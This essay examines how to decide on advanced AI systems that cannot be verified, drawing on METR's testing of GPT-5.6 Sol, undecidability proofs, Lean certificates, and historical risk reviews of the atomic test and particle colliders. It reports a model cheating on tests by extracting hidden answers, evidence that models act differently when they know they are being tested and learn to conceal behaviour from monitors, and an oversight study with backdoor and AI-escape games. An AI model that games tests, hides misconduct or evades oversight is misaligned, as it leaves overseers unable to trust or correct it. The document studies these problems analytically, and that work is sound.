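# Deciding how to treat an advanced AI that cannot be verified, and who should decide

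## What cannot be verified about an advanced AI, and what choices remain

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that developers train on very large collections of text and other data instead of writing them line by line. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models. A small number of companies build these models, which in 2026 write software, find weaknesses in computer networks and prove mathematical theorems. Some researchers expect the same line of development to lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Training sets billions of numerical values inside a model, and nobody can yet tell from those values everything the model can do or how it will act in a new situation.

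Even so, a company has to decide whether to sell each model, a government whether to allow the sale, and a hospital or ministry whether to act on the model's advice. A stance is the course a decision-maker takes toward a system, ranging from prohibiting it to relying on its judgement. Ideally, decision-makers would choose a stance after verification, which means establishing, by a method others can check, that the system has or lacks a stated property. A developer's private confidence is not verification, nor is a test that nobody outside the company can repeat or inspect.

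Four things about an advanced AI may escape verification:

- the upper limit of its capabilities
- its dispositions, that is, how it tends to behave across situations, including those in which nobody is watching
- the truth of its outputs, when these are too hard for people to check
- the developer's own claims about its safety, when outsiders lack the access to test them

These problems are worth separating because they have different remedies. Opening a company's records to inspectors would greatly help them check the developer's claims, but it would not help them check a 200-page proof they cannot follow.

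### Capabilities, dispositions and the developer's word

A successful test shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more attempts. Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, a process called elicitation, but they cannot show that they have finished. Developers and some laws rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. If testers underestimate a model, it can cross a threshold without the developer adding those safeguards.

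In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit research group that measures AI capabilities, ran into a different version of the difficulty when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

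GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If they count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Excluding them leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data and gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

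METR regarded none of these figures as a robust measurement. Breaking into a test's hidden files takes a different skill from the one the tasks should measure. One could still argue that this cheating ought to count, and more runs of the same test would not settle the disagreement. METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared. The inference is reasonable, but it is weaker than a measurement and depends partly on the developer's figures. Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, is a simpler quantity that leaves less room for cheating. But nobody can convert a given log-perplexity into a list of the dangerous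 tasks a model can perform.

Dispositions are even harder to verify, because a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published experiments in which they edited the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13% to 24% when they removed thoughts about being tested, and fell by about a quarter when they inserted such thoughts. Because the rest of the scenario stayed the same, this is evidence that these thoughts affect behaviour. However, the experiments covered only awareness that a model puts into words, and a model could in principle recognise a test without writing that it had.

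The awareness also seems to grow without anyone training for it. In one experimental model, it rose during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) from about 2% to the 20.6% reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). OpenAI has since found that reasoning about being evaluated increased in its o3 and newer models during capabilities-focused training, and that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

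Testers can search for such thoughts through chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of unwanted intentions or actions. The method depends on the written reasoning reflecting what drives the model's behavior. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites experiments in which training against a monitor encouraged concealment, and others in which monitoring became less reliable once the models had information about it.

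GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring detected incidents. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would become more worried, because they might have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it means that a decision-maker cannot tell from a clean record whether a model behaves well or hides its misconduct. METR considers it impossible to settle this with the usual pre-release tests. Doing so would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

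METR's access was generous by the standards of the field but still fell short of this. METR could use the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw written reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR understood their review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI abused this right, but outside readers have to trust that account. METR also had to trust OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire.

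### What computability theory rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that limits the alternative to these fragile tests of behaviour, which is to prove from the program itself that it is safe. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can take every possible program and always finish with a correct answer about whether the program has that property.

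*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuition for why. Suppose someone had built a perfect verifier, which reads a model's code and labels the model aligned or misaligned, where "aligned" means that a fixed judge approves of every output. One could then write a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and does the opposite of the verdict. If the verifier labels this model aligned, the model gives an output that the judge rejects. If the verifier labels it misaligned, the model gives only outputs that the judge approves. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so no perfect verifier can exist.

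*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of argument to harm. It starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop or run for ever. The argument then takes four steps.

1. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) exists which always reports correctly whether program R, running on input D, harms humans.
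2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which first runs T on I in isolation and then runs a routine that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful routine.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so the function Harm cannot exist.

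To extend this argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program and that its input is as complex as the state of the world. Under these assumptions, no single algorithm can decide in every case whether to let the system act. They also conclude from Rice's theorem that no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

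In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argues that a limit on what can be decided about arbitrary programs does not rule out proofs about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved far more complicated programs correct. Designers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, in which case the added assumption fails. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof of a program's correctness, works for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they doubt that anything so restricted could help with epidemics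 or poverty, the problems people want superintelligence to address. The remaining disagreement is over whether a system can be narrow enough to prove safe and still be worth having, which Rice's theorem does not settle.

Melo and colleagues try to supply the restriction by requiring that the system always halts. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes because it involves a fixed amount of calculation. If the input is L bits long, one could in principle try all 2^L possible inputs and have the judge check each output, so alignment is decidable. This is impractical, because even an input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, allows some 10^301 combinations. The guarantee also disappears once someone runs the model in an open-ended loop, as developers do when they turn it into an agent that acts over many steps. An agent can be made to halt by adding a counter,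 or a similar mechanism, that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. Melo and colleagues are clear that a system that halts may still be misaligned. Halting only makes the question decidable, and someone still has to define the judge.

For the models that exist in 2026, undecidability is probably a smaller obstacle than the amount of computation verification needs and the lack of a definition of safety precise enough to prove anything about. Großmann lists results that support this. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so every known method can need a search that grows extremely fast with the size of the network. Finitely many observations also cannot in general certify a property over an unlimited range of inputs. As Großmann says, these are worst-case results, and a particular system may be much easier to verify. He also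 discusses a 2024 proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which would combine a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier to give quantitative guarantees. He objects that such a guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model behind it.

Rice's theorem leaves a decision-maker more options than the title of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper suggests. It rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, but it allows one that certifies a program only when it has found a proof and otherwise returns "don't know". Such a checker would never pass a dangerous program, provided its definition of danger was correct, but it would fail to pass many harmless ones. Somebody then has to decide what happens to the systems with no verdict, and the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof, the duty to produce the evidence. If the developer carries it,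 an unproved system stays switched off, and if the critics carry it, the system runs. Accepting approximate answers also leaves a choice that mathematics cannot settle, which is how small the rate of error has to be. Alfonseca and colleagues write that even in the best case there remains an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

### Proofs that a machine can check

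In one field, mathematics, people have found a way to trust outputs that are too hard for them to check by hand. Lean is a language for writing proofs in such detail that a small computer program, the kernel, can check every step. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a commentary on AI-written proofs by the company noze, describes this as shifting trust from the model to the kernel. The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof, or on whether the model is honest or reliable in other respects. A person still has to read the formal statement at the top to see whether it matches the announced theorem.

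OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, followed this pattern. The model itself wrote a Lean certificate for each of the ten results. But experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. A Lean certificate can't address that complaint, because Lean's kernel checks only whether a conclusion follows, not whether it is new or important.

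On 6 October 2026, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an unreleased model to which OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more.

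Mathematicians disagreed about how much this mattered. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is concerned about the proofs without a Lean check. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, because without that list outsiders cannot judge how reliable the model is. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and just one had a formal check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). For the rest, the community has to find people with the knowledge and patience to read them, as it did before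 computers.

No existing tool can check the claim "this model is safe" the way Lean checks a proof. Lean checks theorems stated exactly in a formal language, but people disagree about what safety consists of, and Großmann argues that human values do not supply a single fixed target to check against. A proof is also finite and stays valid once it has passed, whereas a model's behaviour depends on its users, the tools they connect to it and the other systems around it, all of which change after release. The nearest equivalent is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Human readers judge the argument, and it may contain mistakes.

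A correct output does not show that the model that produced it is trustworthy. Lean, a proof checker, would pass a correct proof from a model that cheats on every other task. This suggests one cautious way to use a system that nobody can verify: accept only the outputs that a trusted checker has passed. That works for theorems and some software, but not for a diagnosis, a military assessment or a recommendation on tax policy.

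### The range of stances

The most restrictive choice is prohibition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, holds that extinction from AI is a real possibility and that the only reasonable response is to stop all AI development until somebody solves the alignment problem. Großmann, who quotes this position, doubts that anyone ever will, so a pause on these terms could be permanent. A pause without a set end date lasts until some condition is met, and it amounts to a prohibition if nobody can verify that the condition has been met.

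A developer can instead keep a model internal. OpenAI has done so with the model that produced the 722 manuscripts, publishing its outputs but giving no release date. This exposes the public less, but staff and automated agents inside the company may still use the model, and some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR came from internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. Limited access lets selected users in, or offers the public a version with certain functions switched off. Full release opens the system to anyone, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numerical values that make up the model), it cannot take them back.

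At the far end, people rely on the system's own judgement. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, work out what could justify this for public decisions such as tax rates. They call an AI aligned if it always takes the actions that maximise society's expected welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. Since that is too much to ask exactly, they look for a policy that comes within a tolerance ε of the best possible one with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that such a policy exists if there is a sufficiently accurate world model, meaning an estimate of how each action would change society. For every state and action the requirement is

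D(p ‖ p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8 ΔW²)

The left side measures how far the predicted probabilities p̂ lie from the true ones p, γ is the discount factor for future welfare, and ΔW is the gap between the worst and the best possible total. With a tolerance of a tenth of that gap and γ = 0.9, the permitted error is about 0.000000125. No existing model of an economy is nearly that accurate. Berdoz and Wattenhofer recognise that the condition is hard to meet, and they propose a weaker safeguard that can be applied to any AI, however opaque. It blocks actions that might lead to a state in which even the best policy would give unsatisfactory results. But the safeguard also needs a world model to predict where an action might lead, so the forecast has to be verified instead of the AI.

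A decision-maker who declines to choose still ends up with one of these stances. When a company postpones a decision about release, the model stays internal and people there may keep using it. When a legislature passes no law, developers decide. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution to alignment may hold back measures that are already needed. But some releases cannot be undone, which is a reason to wait. Inaction therefore needs the same scrutiny as any other stance.

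A decision can also be justified while its object remains uncertain. In negligence law, as Großmann notes, courts judge an act by what people could have known at the time, and a bad outcome alone does not prove fault. Philosophers of science discuss a related problem under the name of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, whose costs bear on how much evidence is enough. A simple calculation shows the connection. Let p be the probability that releasing a system causes some harm, H the cost of that harm, and B the benefit that people lose if they withhold a system that would have been harmless. Release has the lower expected cost when pH < (1 − p)B, which is the same as

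p < B / (B + H)

If the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit, p has to be below 1%. The right-hand side is the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm that the decision-maker will tolerate. Two people can agree on the evidence and still disagree about release because they assign different values to H. Someone who thinks that no benefit could offset human extinction will set the threshold at zero, and only proof will satisfy them.

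The probability p must also cover the whole period of use. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has about a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million independent uses, which is why Großmann doubts that near-perfect alignment is good enough for systems that millions of people use. For frontier models, nobody has a verified value of p, only estimates from tests like METR's. B and H also depend on whose gains and losses count. A developer gets much of the benefit from a release, while people who never used the system may bear much of the harm. The same estimate of p can therefore justify release if only the developer's gains and losses are counted, but prohibition if only those people's are.

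## Scientists decide: the first atomic test, particle colliders and the Asilomar conference

Some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb feared, at least briefly, that it could destroy all life on Earth, and the group had to decide whether to set it off. Molecular biologists faced a similar but more practical choice in 1974, and particle physicists faced a more speculative one around 2000. In each case, the people who judged the danger also wanted the work to go ahead, and they decided largely among themselves how much danger was acceptable.

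### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

At a 1942 meeting of about eight physicists at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide violently enough can fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the neighbouring air until it reacted too, and so on through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe told this story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan reproduces in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe later led the theoretical division of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head its Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea seriously enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile examined the problem himself and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

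Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, and in August 1946 Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a full calculation. The first test, Trinity, had taken place a year earlier, but Bethe insisted that the physicists had settled the question before it. The calculation compares how fast nuclear reactions add energy to a region of hot air with how fast the air's electrons radiate energy, which escapes because air is transparent. The reactions can spread only if they add energy faster than the radiation carries it away.

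Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that every close collision caused a reaction and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to use up more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear material and put all of the energy into the air, but the Trinity bomb contained only about six kilograms of plutonium.

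Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary of their report, which states that the losses "always overcompensate the gains". On the report's last page, however, the three physicists said they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. Time reported that Bethe told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", but according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he later called it "simply impossible". Two physicists at the Livermore laboratory supported the stronger claim in 1979, when they concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

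In Bethe's account, only physicists discussed the matter. Compton, who had the authority to stop the work, never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one. Because the project was secret, nobody could have asked the people whose lives were supposedly at stake. In Germany, the question did reach political leaders. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely and got no clear answer. Nautilus quotes Speer's recollection that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the prospect but sometimes joked about it.

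Before an underwater test in 1946, the eminent physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that any argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but a better calculation would not have answered his objection, because he opposed taking the risk at all.

### The limit attributed to Compton

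The best-known number in this story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement. By her account, Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and the calculation put it slightly lower.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), points out that the Konopinski report contains no probability and nothing from which one could be derived. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". Bethe also thought that Buck had misunderstood Compton. An article in Nautilus even questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost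 word for word.

Kent nevertheless thinks Compton probably said it. Buck had in effect accused Compton of gambling with humanity's future, and as far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected her. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million. A 2025 paper on AI oversight, discussed below, gives it as three in 100,000, which is about ninety times as high.

If Compton did set this limit, it was not obviously cautious. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a risk of three in a million means about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Buck's article also includes the remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance" of ending mankind. Taken literally, that rules out any risk at all, so it fits badly with a limit of three in a million.

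### The collider safety reviews

Particle colliders accelerate beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the planet. The physicists who reviewed the risk paid most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If a stable, negatively charged strangelet could exist and the collider made one, it might absorb nuclei one after another until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against such an object convincing, but strange matter was poorly understood, so the reviewers also looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone.

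They found it in cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If collisions like those at RHIC readily produced killer strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago, so its survival puts an upper limit on the danger. However, a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up, whereas one made in a head-on collision inside a collider could be almost at rest. In a review for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, Arnon Dar and colleagues therefore used collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Stars would eventually absorb the resulting strangelets and explode, so the observed number of supernovae limits how many strangelets there can be.

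These limits depend on assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave. Brookhaven's own reviewers, Wit Busza and colleagues, gave three limits, one for each set of assumptions. Kent multiplied such limits by the world's population, then about six billion, to get the expected number of deaths if the risk were as high as the limit.

| Review and assumptions | Upper limit on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that limit |
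|---|---|---|
| Busza and colleagues, least cautious | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main limit | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Busza and colleagues, intermediate | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Busza and colleagues, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent stresses that these are limits, not estimates, and that the true risk may well be zero. He objects to what the physicists called safe. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues gave a weaker limit of about one in 10,000 and said it left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their own limit does not rule out a high probability of destroying the Earth over that period.

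Kent guesses that the Brookhaven reviewers went wrong by treating the Moon's survival as overwhelming evidence that RHIC was safe. Its survival is strong evidence against a near-certain catastrophe but hardly any evidence against a risk of one in 10,000. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, if a catastrophe at RHIC were almost certain, about 10,000 dangerous strangelets should have formed on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would have been about e^−10,000, which is practically zero. If the chance of catastrophe at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be just one, and the Moon would have survived with a probability of e^−1, or 37%.

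The cosmic-ray argument had other gaps. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Kent noted that strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. If so, those made at RHIC could be dangerous even though almost none made in space would survive long enough to have visible effects. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so people on a lucky planet in a dangerous universe would see much the same evidence as people in a safe one. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years.

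Kent based his estimate of an acceptable risk on British radiation policy, which did not allow a nuclear waste site to impose a risk above one in a million per year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. The world's population, then six billion, is roughly a billion times as many, so the same policy would require the risk of killing everyone to be below one in 10^15 per year. When Kent also counts the people who would otherwise live over the next billion years, the limit falls to one in 10^22.

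Kent partly accepts the objection that this leaves out the benefits of research. He replies that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, whatever its benefits, and that a risk-averse person should regard a two in 100 million chance of killing six billion as at least as bad. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a different standard, under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent finds this irrational, because although everyone now alive will die of natural causes within about 120 years, no industry could excuse killing 10,000 bystanders a year by saying that the deaths would barely show in the statistics.

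The head of the CERN panel rejected Kent's kind of calculation, calling it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who rejects the multiplication needs another way to compare a tiny chance of an enormous loss with a small but certain one.

Kent also objected to theoretical physicists and administrators setting the standard case by case. Brookhaven had used their judgement to reassure the public. After Kent criticised the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues withdrew the reassuring phrases and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, though they still regarded the theoretical arguments as sufficient on their own. The government had already authorised the experiments, partly on the basis of the first version, and as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorisation. He wanted society to agree on acceptable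 limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the fear of black holes. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails:

1. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would decay almost at once.
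2. If it did not decay, it would probably keep its electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth and did no harm.
3. If it was both stable and neutral, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

This was a better design than a single chain of reasoning. Both colliders went ahead despite several lawsuits, and the Earth survived. That outcome supports the reviews less than it seems to, because survival was overwhelmingly likely even at the risk limits Kent considered unacceptable.

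### The chance that the argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10^−40 in a talk. Such a small number is itself a problem, because the chance that somebody has made a mistake is far larger.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A disaster can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, and these cases exclude each other, so

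P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, each term is the chance of disaster in that case multiplied by the chance of the case:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the risk of disaster is one in a thousand if it is. Then

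P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a model in which 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strangelet analysis by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Los Alamos, which had been right that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere, made an error in 1954. Its designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked reactions involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

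The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), which nobody knows how to estimate. If it were one in a billion in the example, the correction would almost disappear. A low value could be right for the LHC, because a mistake in a safety argument does not make a harmless machine dangerous. Ord and colleagues reply that somebody has to argue for the low value. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They found no argument for this in the safety report. They advise using several independent arguments, as Giddings and Mangano did, and having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second team tries to show that the danger is real. The two teams would then criticise each other's work in repeated rounds.

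### Estimating whether weaker AI can oversee stronger AI

The correction matters most when the reported risk is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, points out that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. They also differ enormously between experts, and no evidence comparable to the Moon's survival puts an upper limit on them.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to replace opinion with measurement. Max Tegmark, who had helped find the flaw in the cosmic-ray argument, was one of them. They studied a plan in which a trusted weaker AI supervises a stronger one, and treated it as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Language models played four games:

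- In Mafia, five villagers (Guards) try to identify a secret killer (Houdini) by discussion and voting.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge (Guard) has to choose the true one.
- In Backdoor Code, a Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and a Guard inspects it.
- In Wargames, a Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, a Guard tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens.

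Each model received an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess, for each role. If E_G and E_H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, but only because more capable attackers produced more backdoors that worked, not subtler ones.

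Oversight can also proceed in stages, with each AI that passes inspection overseeing the next, slightly stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability but only its equal at the game, and that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Oversight then succeeds 50% of the time with one stage, 58% with two and 56% with three. Adding stages narrows the gap at each one, which makes that stage more likely to succeed, but it also adds another stage that can fail.

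With the best number of stages and a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Debate's rate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

These figures are weak evidence about the chance of losing control of a real AI. The experiments tested single stages, and the calculation assumes that the stages are independent. The researchers prompted the models to deceive, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. The models, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the 400-point results are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and present the work as a first step. The ranking of the games is more informative than the percentages, because it suggests designing oversight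 so that extra intelligence helps the overseer more than the AI it oversees.

They call the probability of losing control of superintelligence the "Compton constant". Even a modest value would be serious if the risk recurred with each new generation of AI. At 10% per generation, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven generations.

### Who can say which probability is acceptable

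Even if the Los Alamos physicists had established that the risk was exactly three in a million, Compton could not have decided whether to proceed from physics alone. By the threshold formula given earlier, B / (B + H), his limit implies that the end of humanity would be about 333,000 times as bad as losing the benefits of the test. People can argue for or against that ratio, but measurements cannot confirm or refute it.

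The philosopher Richard Rudner made this the basis of a general argument in 1953, in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments". Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be, a problem known as inductive risk. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists cannot avoid value judgements in their work. He also remarked that it would be instructive to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded before the first explosion.

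Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis may serve many purposes, and a probability that is high enough for one may be too low for another, so a scientist could not choose a single correct standard. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of three in a million is already accepting a claim about the evidence, and one can again ask how much checking that claim needs.

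Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in 2000 by showing how early in a study scientists make such judgements. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists examining the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which contained tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made a similar choice in their atmospheric calculation when they exaggerated the reaction rate. This was a sensible judgement about consequences, since underestimating the rate would have been far worse than overestimating it.

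Jeffrey's division of labour is still a useful ideal because it at least makes the choice of threshold visible. The revised Brookhaven review came close to it by giving limits without specifying which was acceptable. But the division works only if somebody else chooses the threshold, and at Brookhaven nobody visibly did.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

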